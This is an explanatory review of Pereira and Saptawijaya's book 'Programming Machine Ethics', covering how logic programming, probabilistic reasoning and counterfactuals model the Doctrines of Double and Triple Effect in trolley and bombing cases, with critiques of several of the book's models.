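# "Programming Machine Ethics" by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya (2016)

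## The book, its authors and the logic it relies on

*Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) is a 175-page monograph by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. Its subject is machine ethics, the attempt to give machines the ability to make or judge moral decisions. Pereira and Saptawijaya use logic programming, in which a programmer writes rules of the form "this is true if these conditions are true" and a computer uses them to answer queries. They argue that logic programming, with a few extensions, can represent and run several kinds of moral reasoning.

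Pereira and Saptawijaya aim to show that logic programming can express rival moral viewpoints, with results that match those in the literature. They offer no moral code for robots. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a handbook chapter that they call a condensed report of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2019) say they do not wish to defend the viewpoints they model or to resolve the dilemmas, on which philosophers themselves disagree. They take their theories "off-the-shelf", as they put it in an earlier position paper, *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, and leave the invention of new ones to philosophers and psychologists. So a program for the Doctrine of Double Effect (a principle about harm, explained below) succeeds if it forbids what the doctrine forbids, even if the doctrine is wrong.

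Much earlier work in the field built one moral theory into one machine. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe several examples in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics* (2015). Jeremy, an adviser program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each possible decision, it multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure, then adds up the results. Jeremy treats the decision with the highest total as the right one. Other researchers encoded duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Thomas Powers worked out how one might formalise Kant's categorical imperative but seems never to have implemented it. Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted working programs and one family of tools that could serve several theories.

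### From the first papers to the book

Pereira is a retired professor of the Universidade Nova de Lisboa and the founding president of the Portuguese Artificial Intelligence Association. Saptawijaya teaches at the Universitas Indonesia and earned a doctorate at Pereira's university in 2015. They began publishing together on morality in 2007, with programs for the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Papers in 2009 and 2011 added a second moral principle. In 2012, together with The Anh Han, they wrote about cases in which nobody knows for certain what the agent did, and in 2014 they turned to counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if the past had been different.

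Saptawijaya's doctoral thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015), combined these lines of work. Part of it develops new techniques for running the required kinds of reasoning efficiently and in combination. The rest applies them to moral permissibility, uncertain actions, moral rules that change while the agent is acting, and the justification of past decisions. The book keeps all four applications and adds a part on groups of agents.

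The book has eleven chapters in three parts, "The Individual Realm", "The Collective Realm" and "Coda", with a foreword by Selmer Bringsjord, another machine ethics researcher. Most of the technical work is in the first part. Chapter 3, *Significant moral facets amenable to logic programming*, identifies three topics from philosophy and psychology that seem suited to programming: permissibility, the interplay of quick and deliberate judgment, and counterfactual thinking. Chapter 4 introduces logic programming and pairs its features with those topics. Another chapter, *Counterfactuals in logic programming*, develops a procedure for evaluating counterfactuals by adapting the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach without the probabilities. Chapter 7, *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments*, presents the three systems that run the examples. Two of them, ACORDA and Probabilistic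 EPA, already existed and had no special connection with ethics; Pereira and Saptawijaya developed the third, QUALM, for the book. Chapter 8, *Modeling morality using logic programming*, applies the systems to the moral cases.

### The collective part

The collective part uses evolutionary game theory to study how cooperation and moral norms can arise and last in a population. Researchers simulate many simple agents that play a game against one another, each with a fixed strategy. Now and then an agent switches to a strategy that earns more, so successful strategies spread.

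In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates, giving up some payoff to benefit the other, or defects. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. To study commitment, Pereira, Han, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts let a player pay to propose a deal before the game. A partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. If the partner refuses, they don't play and neither earns anything. Some cheats in the simulated population accepted deals and broke them, while others cooperated when someone proposed a deal but never paid to propose one.

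Substantial cooperation emerged when the benefit of cooperating justified the cost of arranging a deal. High compensation drove out agents who broke deals. Free-riders fell behind because they defected against each other, while proposers cooperated among themselves. Commitment also produced more cooperation than punishing defectors without a prior agreement. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe these findings without the figures, which are in the underlying papers. They also leave open how far results about reasoning individuals carry over to evolving populations. The agents in these games choose from a fixed set of strategies and run none of the moral programs from the part of the book on individuals, so connecting the two realms is mostly left to future research.

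### Logic programming through one small program

The individual part needs more background. *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) covers most of it with a toy example in which someone finds the city library closed and wonders why.

```
close_library ← weekend.
close_library ← not weekend, absent.
absent ← strike.
```

Each line is a rule, in which the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The library is closed if it is the weekend. It is also closed if it is not the weekend and the librarians are absent. The librarians are absent if there is a strike. A rule with no conditions is a fact. For example, the line `strike.` would state that there is a strike.

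The word `not` expresses default negation, which differs from negation in ordinary logic. The computer concludes `not absent` if every attempt to derive `absent` from the rules fails, even without proof that the librarians are at work. People read a railway timetable in the same way when they conclude that there is no train at 3:15 because none is listed. Such conclusions are provisional, since a new fact can overturn them without any of the old rules being wrong. This suits moral principles with exceptions, where an act counts as forbidden until some further consideration turns up.

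No rule settles whether it is the weekend or whether there is a strike. These are abducibles, hypotheses that the system may assume to be true or false. Abduction is reasoning that finds hypotheses that would make a goal or an observation true. The system works backwards from the query `close_library`. The first rule leads to `weekend`, an abducible, so `weekend` is one solution. The second rule requires `not weekend` and `absent`, and the third rule reduces `absent` to `strike`, so the other solution is a weekday with a strike. If the query is instead how the library could be open, the system must make both closing rules fail, and it finds a single answer, a weekday without a strike.

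In the book's dilemmas, the abducibles usually stand for actions, such as diverting a trolley. The same search works backward from a goal to the actions an agent could take to achieve it.

Now suppose that renovation also keeps librarians away:

```
absent ← renovation.
```

The query gains a third solution, a weekday with renovation. But the city permits renovation only at weekends, and the programmer can write this down as an integrity constraint, a rule that excludes any solution in which a stated combination of conditions holds:

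```
false ← not weekend, renovation.
```

A weekday renovation would make `false` true, so the system rejects that solution. It rejects any solution that violates a constraint, whatever its other merits, which makes constraints well suited to expressing moral prohibitions.

Preferences apply later and only rank the solutions that remain, once the system has computed what follows from each. The library example contains no preferences, so the following addition is invented. A city manager can choose between the two remaining solutions, closing the library at a weekend or letting a weekday strike go ahead. Further rules give the number of readers turned away as 40 for the weekend closure and 300 for the strike. A rule that prefers the smaller number picks the weekend closure. Saptawijaya and Pereira call this an a posteriori preference because the solutions can be ranked only after their consequences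 have been computed. If the numbers counted deaths instead of readers turned away, the same rule would perform a simple utilitarian calculation.

The last basic ingredient is updating, which means adding facts or rules to a running program, or switching them off, as circumstances change. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's method, the system gives a changeable rule one extra condition, the rule's own name. Asserting the name turns the rule on from then on, unless a later assertion of the name's negation turns it off; the most recent assertion prevails. If the city finds temporary staff to cover for librarians during renovations, the programmer can switch off the renovation rule and leave the rest of the program alone.

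Pereira and Saptawijaya also rely on tabling, a technique for storing answers so that the system need not compute them twice. Reusing abductive solutions requires some care because they may conflict with what the system has already assumed. Suppose the system has stored both explanations of the closed library, and a later query assumes that it is a weekday. The stored answer `weekend` conflicts with that assumption, so the system uses the strike explanation instead.

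### Two doctrines about harm

The Doctrine of Double Effect applies to acts that do both good and harm. It holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a greater good, but not as an intended means to it. Trolley cases are the usual illustration. In one, a bystander diverts a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. His death is a side effect, because the five would have been just as safe if the side track had been empty. In another, someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, which makes harming him the means of saving the five. The doctrine permits the diversion and forbids the push, though one person dies and five live in both cases.

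The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a refinement, the Doctrine of Triple Effect, which distinguishes doing something *in order that* a harm occur from doing it *because* the harm will occur. It still forbids the first, but permits some acts that an agent performs only because harm will occur.

The distinction matters when the side track loops back towards the five. A heavy man sits on the loop, and his body will stop the trolley. Without him, the diverted trolley would come round and kill the five anyway. Hitting him therefore looks like a means of saving them, and Double Effect condemns the diversion. Yet most philosophers find the diversion permissible, as Saptawijaya and Pereira note. On Kamm's account, the agent diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. One may doubt whether such a fine distinction marks a real difference in anyone's mind. The doubt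 is also a practical problem for a programmer, because a program has no access to the agent's motives and has to use some feature of the case in their place.

### Quick judgment, slow judgment and reasonable agreement

The dual-process model comes from psychology. According to Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Joshua Greene, moral judgment draws on a controlled, deliberate process that tends towards utilitarian verdicts (save the most lives) and an automatic, emotional one that tends towards deontological verdicts (do not use harm as a means). In their account, the two compete in hard dilemmas, whereas Ron Mallon and Shaun Nichols hold that they cooperate, with moral rules shaping even the quick judgments people struggle to justify.

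Contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. To decide whether an act is permissible, one takes a general principle and asks whether any consideration justifies an exception to it.

Scanlon's views fit awkwardly with the doctrines of Double Effect and Triple Effect. Saptawijaya and Pereira report that he thinks Double Effect appeals to people because they confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the agent decided on it for good reasons. Intention generally bears on the second question, with some exceptions such as threats and discrimination. Even so, the handbook chapter uses Triple Effect to justify an exception within a Scanlonian argument. A project that aims only to express viewpoints can combine them without contradicting itself, but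 the combination should not be mistaken for Scanlon's own position.

### Matching viewpoints to features

The table below shows how Saptawijaya and Pereira pair the moral viewpoints with programming features. Probabilistic logic programming, in the last row, attaches probabilities to a program's conclusions.

| Moral viewpoint | Programming feature | How the feature serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Double Effect | Integrity constraints; counterfactuals | A constraint excludes intentional killing; a counterfactual tests whether the goal depended on the harm |
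| Triple Effect | The same, with updating | The definition of intentional killing changes; new information can justify an exception to Double Effect |
| Dual processes in competition | Integrity constraints against a posteriori preferences | Constraints deliver the deontological verdict, preferences the utilitarian one |
| Dual processes in cooperation | Tabling with abduction | Stored decisions feed into fresh deliberation |
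| Contractualism | Updating, probabilistic logic programming, counterfactuals | New evidence or new rules defeat an earlier justification |

Some of these pairings are much closer than others. A constraint suits Double Effect well because both exclude a whole class of acts, whatever their benefits. The constraint is just `false ← intentional_killing`. All the moral content is in the rules that define `intentional_killing`, and those rules vary with the case and with the doctrine the programmer wants to uphold.

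The pairing of constraints with quick, emotional judgment is looser. Saptawijaya and Pereira reason that a preference takes more work than a constraint, because the system must compute the consequences of each solution before it can compare them. This is true, but the system also has to work out whether an action amounts to intentional killing, by the same kind of derivation. "Reactive" therefore describes the constraint's place in the procedure better than its speed. The label fits tabling better, since looking up a stored decision spares the system the reasoning that first produced it.

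Contractualism fits the logic least well. Updating handles exceptions well, because a new rule or piece of evidence can overturn an earlier verdict. But Saptawijaya and Pereira concede that they model only an informal kind of argumentation, and they leave a formal framework to later research. The programs also don't check whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, which is the central test of Scanlon's theory. The programmer supplies the principles and possible exceptions, and the system works out which of them apply.

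## Trolley cases and a jury trial: constraints, preferences and probabilities

The trolley programs are the simplest example of this division of labour. In chapter 8, Pereira and Saptawijaya model several trolley cases in ACORDA, one of the two older systems they reused. The programs themselves are in their earlier paper *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), which covers six cases. In each, someone can save the five people in the trolley's path, but one man will die as a result.

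Pereira and Saptawijaya count a program's decision as appropriate if it agrees with what most people decide. For the six cases, they rely on a summary of people's verdicts by John Mikhail, who studies moral judgment. Percentages for four of the cases come from *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail. For that study, about 5,000 visitors to a website judged the dilemmas. They came from 120 countries, though most were from English-speaking ones. In the study's version of Bystander, a passenger on the train makes the decision.

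| Case | The act that saves the five | Judgment listed in 2009 | Share calling it permissible (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills a man | Permissible | 89% |
| Footbridge | Shove a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley | Impermissible | 11% |
| Loop Track | Throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a looping side track, where a heavy man's body slows it | Impermissible | 56% |
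| Man-in-front | Throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where a heavy object slows it but a man in front of the object dies | Permissible | 72% |
| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path | Impermissible | – |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that brings down a footbridge in the trolley's path, killing the man on it | Permissible | – |

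The two columns differ on Loop Track. The 2009 paper lists the diversion as impermissible, but a majority (56%) of Hauser and colleagues' respondents allowed it. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the same figure in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* (2017), this time alongside the Doctrine of Triple Effect, which permits the diversion. If the majority view is the standard, a program that forbids the diversion gets this case wrong.

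The survey does give Double Effect some support. Hauser and colleagues designed Loop Track and Man-in-front to differ only in whether the man's death is a means or a side effect, and the share of people who permitted the act was 16 percentage points lower when his death was a means. (The gap between Bystander and Footbridge is far larger but harder to interpret, because shoving someone also involves physical contact and creates a new threat.) So people seem to give the distinction some weight without treating it as a ban, and an integrity constraint can't represent that because it can only forbid an act.

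### Running Bystander and Footbridge

ACORDA, which Pereira developed with Gonçalo Lopes, implements what they call prospective logic programming. The system assumes each available action, derives the consequences and chooses among the resulting scenarios. Each scenario is an abductive stable model, a consistent set of conclusions containing the assumed action and its consequences.

Bystander has two abducibles, watching and throwing the switch, and the program declares that the agent must choose one of them. Slightly simplified, the rules about their consequences are:

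```
end(die(5)) ← watching.
turn_side ← throwing_switch.
kill(1) ← turn_side, on_side(man).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← turn_side, kill(N).
```

`N` is the number of people the action kills. The label `ni_kill` marks a killing as not intentional, and other programs use `i_kill` for an intentional one. The constraint against intentional killing then needs only a definition, which for Double Effect is one line:

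```
intentional_killing ← end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
```

Another constraint requires every scenario to reach some ending, so the system has to work out the consequences of both actions. Watching leads to `end(die(5))`. Throwing the switch turns the trolley, which kills one man, and leads to `end(save_men, ni_kill(1))`. Neither ending contains `i_kill`, so both scenarios satisfy the constraint against intentional killing and go on to the a posteriori preference. This compares five deaths with one and eliminates watching, so the program throws the switch.

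The preference includes a small moral assumption, because it eliminates acting if both choices would kill the same number of people. It eliminates watching only if acting would kill fewer. With one person on each track, the program would not throw the switch.

In Footbridge, the agent, Ian, can watch or shove whatever heavy thing is standing next to him:

```
on_track(X) ← shove(X).
kill(1) ← on_track(X), human(X).
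stop_train(X) ← on_track(X), heavy(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) ← stop_train(X), human(X), kill(N).
```

If `X` is the heavy man, shoving him puts him on the track, kills him and stops the trolley. The last rule labels this ending `i_kill(1)`, which makes `intentional_killing` true and violates the constraint. ACORDA therefore discards the scenario before it compares the number of deaths. The only remaining option is to watch, and the five die. With only a preference for fewer deaths, ACORDA would have selected the shove, so the verdict depends on applying the constraint first.

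Pereira and Saptawijaya also tried a version with a rock on the bridge beside the man. Another rule labels the outcome `ni_kill(0)` if the object that stops the trolley is inanimate. The program shoves the rock, so its rules don't forbid shoving in general.

A further variant, in which either a man or a rock is on the bridge but not both, was harder to model. One program covers both possibilities, and the ordinary preference compares scenarios across them. It would eliminate watching when the man is on the bridge because shoving the rock saves more lives, even though there is then no rock to shove. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore replaced the preference for this variant with a special rule that eliminates watching only when the rock is on the bridge.

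When the programs apply the doctrine of Double Effect, they reproduce the listed judgment in all six cases. This is good evidence that the notation can express the doctrine, but much weaker evidence that people reason this way, since Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the judgments when they wrote the rules.

### Who decides what is intentional

The last rule of the Bystander program labels the killing unintentional without giving a reason. If the programmer changed `ni_kill` to `i_kill`, the program would forbid the diversion, even though the tracks, the people and the number of deaths would stay the same.

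Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) make this their main objection in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*. They complain that the program is "told" whether an outcome fits the moral rule. Nothing in the conditions of the Footbridge rule (a human, a stopped train, a death) explains why the killing is intentional, and a programmer could attach the opposite label to the same conditions. Each new case also needs its own program. Berreby and colleagues propose describing the world without moral terms and adding a separate layer of ethical rules, which would determine from causes and effects whether a harm was a means. Their own model includes both the switch and the push as options in a single scenario.

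The objection is right about Bystander but a little unfair to the other five programs, which all use the same test. They label the killing intentional if a human being stops or slows the trolley, and unintentional if an inanimate object does. This is how they distinguish Loop Track from Man-in-front, and Drop Man from Collapse Bridge. The test is a crude check of whether someone's body is the means of rescue, and it works only for stopping trolleys, but the programs do derive the label from what the programmer says is on the track.

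The Triple Effect program relies more heavily on labels. It covers a looping track with a man already on it and an empty one, where the agent can divert the trolley and then shove a man into its path. The programmer names the outcome `standing_hitting` in the first case and `placing_hitting` in the second, and defines only `placing_hitting` as intentional killing. Whether the agent put the man there therefore stands in for the agent's motive.

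Pereira and Saptawijaya support this choice with a feature of ACORDA called inspection, which checks whether something already holds without assuming any further action. A man already on the track passes the check. If the track is empty, the program also has to assume the action of shoving him onto it. A computer can detect this difference, but it may not correspond to a difference in intention. In *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2012), Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira argue that diverting the trolley onto the loop is intentional killing even if the man might get away, because the agent would throw the switch only in the hope that his body will slow the trolley. That reasoning also applies to a man who was already standing there.

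Pereira and Saptawijaya later acknowledged part of the difficulty. They write that using a constraint to express impermissibility "requires the representation to be crafted sufficiently in detail" for the constraint to apply. They present counterfactuals as a way to judge permissibility without such a detailed description.

### When the deaths are uncertain

All the outcomes so far are certain. Han and colleagues allow for uncertain ones with a system that the book calls Probabilistic EPA. It combines P-log, a language for logic programs with probabilities, with Evolution Prospection, which generates and ranks scenarios much as ACORDA does.

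In their revised Bystander case, the five people on the main track may help one another to escape. Each gets help with probability 3/5. A person without help certainly dies, and a person with help dies with probability 4/10. The chance that any one of them dies is therefore

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

The program treats the five deaths as independent, so the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, while throwing the switch is still certain to kill one man.

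Han and colleagues score watching by multiplying five deaths by the probability that all five people die, which gives about 0.54. This is less than the one death from throwing the switch, so the program selects watching. But the score leaves out every outcome in which only some of the five die. The most likely outcome is three deaths, with a probability of about 34%, and it adds nothing to the score. The chance that at least two people die is about 94%. Counting all the outcomes gives 3.2 expected deaths from watching against one, which makes throwing the switch the better choice.

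The mistake also undermines the lesson that Han and colleagues draw from the case. They raise the probability that a helped person dies from 0.4 to 0.6, which lifts the chance of losing all five to 0.254 and the score to about 1.27. The program now throws the switch, and they conclude that a moral decision should depend on the level of uncertainty. That is true in general, but the example doesn't show it, because throwing the switch minimises expected deaths whatever the probability that a helped person dies. Even if help always worked, each person would still have a 40% chance of getting none, so two of the five would be expected to die. To fix the program, one need only add together the five people's individual risks, which P-log can already compute. The fault is in the model and does not count against probabilistic logic programming.

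Han and colleagues also revise Footbridge. In their version, Ian can shove a man off the bridge in the hope that he lands beside a switch, survives and diverts the trolley onto an empty track. The man may instead land on the track and die, and his body may or may not stop the trolley. If he survives, he may take revenge on Ian. The program assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the action with the higher expected utility.

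At first the man has a 70% chance of landing near the switch and, if he lands there, a 50% chance of dying. A helped person on the track has a 40% chance of dying. Shoving then scores −0.76 and watching −0.84, so Ian shoves. When the risk to a helped person falls to 20%, the scores become −0.43 and −0.39, and Ian watches. The program again counts only the loss of all five, and this again matters. The published scores fit a helping probability of 50%. At that probability, watching gives three expected deaths in the second setting and shoving about 2.3, even with the risk of revenge included, so Ian should still shove if the aim is to minimise expected deaths.

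The utilities also raise a moral problem, because revenge on Ian counts as −10, twice as bad as the deaths of all five people. In one run, the man is certain to survive and save everyone if Ian shoves him, and the five are certain to die if Ian doesn't. Ian still chooses to watch when the chance of revenge is 0.6. Han and colleagues note that the decision maker's "benefit and safety precede other factors" here. No constraint prevents this choice, because the revised program has dropped the ban on intentional killing and chooses by expected utility alone. Han and colleagues consider the shove permissible under Triple Effect, since Ian hopes the man will live, but impermissible under Double Effect.

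### The unseen push

In their condensed account of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira keep the example that takes a jury's point of view. A man from the footbridge has died on the track. Ian was on the bridge at the time, but nobody saw what happened. The jury must decide whether Ian shoved the man intentionally and so violated the Doctrine of Double Effect.

Ian may have been running across the bridge in a hurry, and the bridge may have been slippery. Either fact could point to an accident, and each has a prior probability of 0.4. The program gives the probability of an intentional shove for each combination: 0.05 if both facts hold, 0.55 if Ian was running but the bridge was not slippery, 0.45 if the bridge was slippery but Ian was not running, and 0.97 if neither holds. When the jury knows only one of the facts, P-log averages over the other. For instance, if the jury knows only that the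 bridge was slippery, the probability of an intentional shove is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.29.

The possible verdicts are abducibles. "Guilty beyond reasonable doubt" becomes available if the probability is above 0.95, a standard of proof taken from the legal literature, and "not guilty" if it is below 0.6. Between the two the program returns no verdict, which Han and colleagues read as a call for more evidence. They report four situations:

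| What the jury knows | Probability of an intentional shove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was slippery | 0.29 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was not slippery | 0.79 | None |
| Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.97 | Guilty |

The probabilities in the printed program give 0.80 for the third situation, which does not change the outcome. If the jury knows neither fact, the probability is 0.597, and the program acquits Ian by a margin of 0.003. If the jury learns that the bridge was dry, the probability rises to 0.80 and the program no longer acquits him. If a witness then testifies that Ian was running, it drops to 0.55 and the program acquits him again. Saptawijaya and Pereira have such reversals in mind when they combine probabilistic logic programming with contractualism.

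The program works well as a model of changing one's mind on new evidence, but it is less convincing as a model of a criminal trial. A jury that thought guilt 80% likely at the end of a trial would have to acquit, whereas the program would keep waiting. Han and colleagues say they did not intend to capture a court's full complexity.

Double Effect also plays very little part in this example. The program doesn't check whether Ian was trying to save the five, or whether the man's death was a means to that end. An intentional shove out of spite would lead to the same verdict. The verdict depends entirely on the four probabilities of an intentional shove, which Han and colleagues made up for the illustration. If they had written 0.94 instead of 0.97, no evidence about the running or the bridge could have convicted Ian.

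## Bombing, a looping track and a rescue robot: counterfactuals and changing rules

The jury program does not check whether the man's death was a means to an end. QUALM, which Pereira and Saptawijaya developed for the book, can check this by working out what would have happened without the death. It combines abduction, updating and counterfactuals, and runs on XSB Prolog, a logic programming system with built-in tabling.

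The counterfactual procedure is Judea Pearl's without the probabilities. Pearl starts from a causal model in which a few background variables, which the model doesn't explain, determine all the others. To find how likely Y would have been if X had happened, he first revises the probabilities of the background variables using the evidence. He then makes X true in the model, cutting X off from its usual causes, and computes the probability of Y in the altered model.

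Pereira and Saptawijaya keep these three steps. The rules of a logic program serve as the causal model, with each arrow running from cause to effect, and the abducibles serve as background variables. Where Pearl would spread probability over several explanations, they pick one and treat it as fact. Their introductory example is a forest fire:

```
fire ← barbecue, dry_leaves.
fire ← not barbecue, lightning, dry_leaves.
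lightning ← storm.
dry_leaves.
```

Lightning struck and the forest burned. To determine whether the forest would have burned without the lightning, the system first has to explain what happened. There was certainly a storm, and there may also have been a barbecue. Suppose the system chooses the explanation with a storm and no barbecue, and adds it to the program.

The second step imposes the imagined change. The storm still implies lightning, so the system adds a condition to that rule which works as an off switch:

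```
lightning ← storm, not make_not(lightning).
```

Asserting `make_not(lightning)` removes the lightning and leaves the storm in place. In the third step, no rule for `fire` applies because there is neither lightning nor a barbecue, so the forest would not have burned and the counterfactual holds.

If the system had chosen a storm and a barbecue as its explanation, the forest would have burned anyway and the counterfactual would have failed. The answer therefore depends on the explanation chosen in the first step. Pereira and Saptawijaya leave that choice to constraints or preferences, and suggest that one could also test the counterfactual under every explanation.

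QUALM does not delete rules, because it may need them later to justify a decision. It gives the imagined change a time such as 1.01, between the observed state at time 1 and the present at time 2, and can cancel the change at 1.02.

### Means and side effects

The moral test is whether one counterfactual is true: if the harm had not occurred, the agent would not have achieved the goal. If it is true, the harm was a means to the goal, and Double Effect forbids the action. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect and the action is permissible.

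Pereira and Saptawijaya apply the test to two cases from Scanlon. Terror bombers kill civilians so that the frightened enemy will end the war. Tactical bombers destroy a military target, which also ends the war, and foresee that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Double Effect forbids terror bombing and permits tactical bombing. The terror bombing program, with its names slightly changed, is a single chain:

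```
war_ends ← enemy_terrified.
enemy_terrified ← civilians_die.
civilians_die ← civilian_target_hit.
civilian_target_hit ← terror_bombing.
```

The observed facts are that civilians died and the war ended, and the only explanation is `terror_bombing`. QUALM then sets `civilians_die` to false. Nothing else in the program can terrorise the enemy, so the war goes on. The deaths were therefore a means of ending the war, which makes terror bombing impermissible.

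In the tactical program, nothing depends on the deaths:

```
war_ends ← military_target_hit.
military_target_hit ← tactical_bombing.
civilians_die ← tactical_bombing.
```

In the tactical bombing case, if QUALM removes the deaths from the scenario, the bombs still hit the military target and the war still ends. The deaths are therefore a side effect, so the bombing is permissible.

This improves on the ACORDA programs because no rule labels a killing as intentional, and the same question gives the expected verdict in both cases. Berreby and colleagues' complaint that the program is "told" the answer has much less force here.

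The programmer still has to write down the causal chain, though, and small choices can change the verdict. Suppose the second rule of the terror program were `enemy_terrified ← civilian_target_hit`, on the theory that bombs falling on a city frighten people whether or not anyone dies. The war would then end even without the deaths, so terror bombing would pass the test.

The test also covers only part of the Doctrine of Double Effect. Liao's version, in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008), also requires that the good be proportionate to the harm and that there be no better way to achieve it. A tactical bombing that killed a million people to shorten a war by a day would pass the counterfactual test. In the ACORDA programs, the preference for fewer deaths partly covered these missing requirements.

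### When either bombing would have ended the war

The next case is invented, not taken from Pereira and Saptawijaya. A country carries out both bombings on the same day, and either would have been enough to end the war. We can model this by merging the two programs and adding the observation that bombs fell on both targets. The only explanation is then that both attacks took place. If we then remove the civilian deaths, the enemy is no longer terrified, but it has still lost its military target, so the war still ends. The counterfactual therefore fails, the deaths count as a side effect, and terror bombing passes the test.

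This can't be the right reading of Double Effect. The terror bombers had the same plan as before and killed civilians for the same reason, so a second raid somewhere else doesn't turn those deaths into a side effect. The test is wrong to count something as a means only if the goal would have failed without it, because another means might have achieved the same goal.

The forest fire with a barbecue looks similar, but there the procedure gives the right answer. The question is whether the forest would have burned without the lightning, and it would have. Whether the lightning helped to cause the fire is a separate question, which Pereira and Saptawijaya don't raise. Their program also never treats both as causes of the same fire, since its second rule lets lightning start a fire only if there was no barbecue.

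Pereira and Saptawijaya also consider two allied countries, *a* and *b*, that carry out a terror bombing together. The civilian deaths caused by either country are enough to terrorise the enemy. If *a* had killed no civilians, the war would still have ended because of *b*, and vice versa, so each country could use the other as an excuse. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore treat the bombing as a joint action and change the "if" part of the counterfactual to cover both countries: if neither *a* nor *b* had killed civilians, the war would not have ended. This counterfactual is true, so the joint bombing is impermissible.

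That repair doesn't help with the invented case. One could widen the "if" part to "if no civilians had died and nobody had bombed the military target", and the war would have gone on. But the same is true of an ordinary tactical bombing, so the widened test would forbid that too. The repair works for the allies because both sufficient causes are harms.

Pereira and Saptawijaya consider merging the two bombing programs and suggest adding the constraint `false ← terror_bombing, tactical_bombing`, so that the system has to choose between the attacks. This makes sense for a general deciding which attack to order, but it is no use to a court judging a war in which both took place.

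### The looping track

The Loop program, with its names written out, is:

```
save ← hit.
hit ← trolley_on_side_track, man_on_side_track.
trolley_on_side_track ← divert.
man_on_side_track.
```

The counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died" holds, so diverting the trolley is impermissible under Double Effect.

For Triple Effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a second counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him. This counterfactual fails in Loop, where nobody pushed him. They conclude that Triple Effect permits the diversion, since the trolley hits the man only because he is already there.

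They contrast this with Loop-Push, in which the side track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it. The fact `man_on_side_track` becomes a rule, `man_on_side_track ← push`, and `push` becomes an abducible. The explanation of the rescue now includes two actions, diverting the trolley and pushing the man. Without the push, the trolley would have hit nobody. Both counterfactuals hold, and both doctrines forbid what the agent did.

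The second counterfactual fails in Loop because the program contains no push for QUALM to explain. QUALM begins by explaining the facts that a counterfactual denies, so it can evaluate what would have happened without a push only if there was a push. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, defend this requirement on the ground that the counterfactual would otherwise be trivial or irrelevant. A counterfactual about luring the man onto the track or tying him down would fail in the same way. Passing the test therefore shows only that the agent did not do the thing the programmer thought to ask about.

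### "Because" and "in order that"

Whether a push is the right thing to ask about depends on what Kamm meant by her distinction. As Liao explains, she illustrates it with a party whose hosts want to have fun but wouldn't give it if they had to clean up alone afterwards. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They give the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order that* the guests feel indebted. The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes the general pattern in *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect* (2020). An act has an intended good effect and a foreseen bad effect. The bad effect leads to a further good, which the agent doesn't intend but which is one of the reasons for acting.

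In Loop, Kamm takes the intended good to be stopping the trolley from hitting the five from the front. Diverting the trolley creates a new threat, because it will come round and hit them from behind, and the collision with the man removes that threat. The Loop program can't express any of this because it has only one goal, `save`, and one way of reaching it, `hit`.

This is closer to Liao's view of the case than to Kamm's. Liao finds it implausible that the agent aims only to protect the five from being hit from the front, since being hit from behind would be just as lethal. On his view, the aim must be to stop the trolley from hitting them at all. A program that followed Kamm would have to represent the two threats separately.

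Kamm treats extra actions as evidence of intention. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, she argues that people who intend a result look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and avoid intentions that conflict with it. Someone who diverts the trolley in Loop need not do any of this, and could even try to get the man out of the way afterwards. In her Extra Push Case, the diverted trolley will jump over the man and return to the five unless the agent gives it another push. That push would show an intention to hit him.

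Pereira and Saptawijaya refer to this case when they introduce Loop-Push, but Kamm's agent pushes the trolley, and the man is already on the track. Their question about pushing the man would not cover her case, although a programmer could easily add one about pushing the trolley.

An extra push is thus a reasonable sign of intention on Kamm's account, but the absence of one proves little. Liao imagines a party where your enemy asks you to pass a tray, unaware that it contains nuts he is deathly allergic to. You pass it, meaning to kill him, and do nothing beyond what good manners require. Liao uses the case against Kamm's reading of Bratman, but it is also a problem for a program that infers intention from extra actions.

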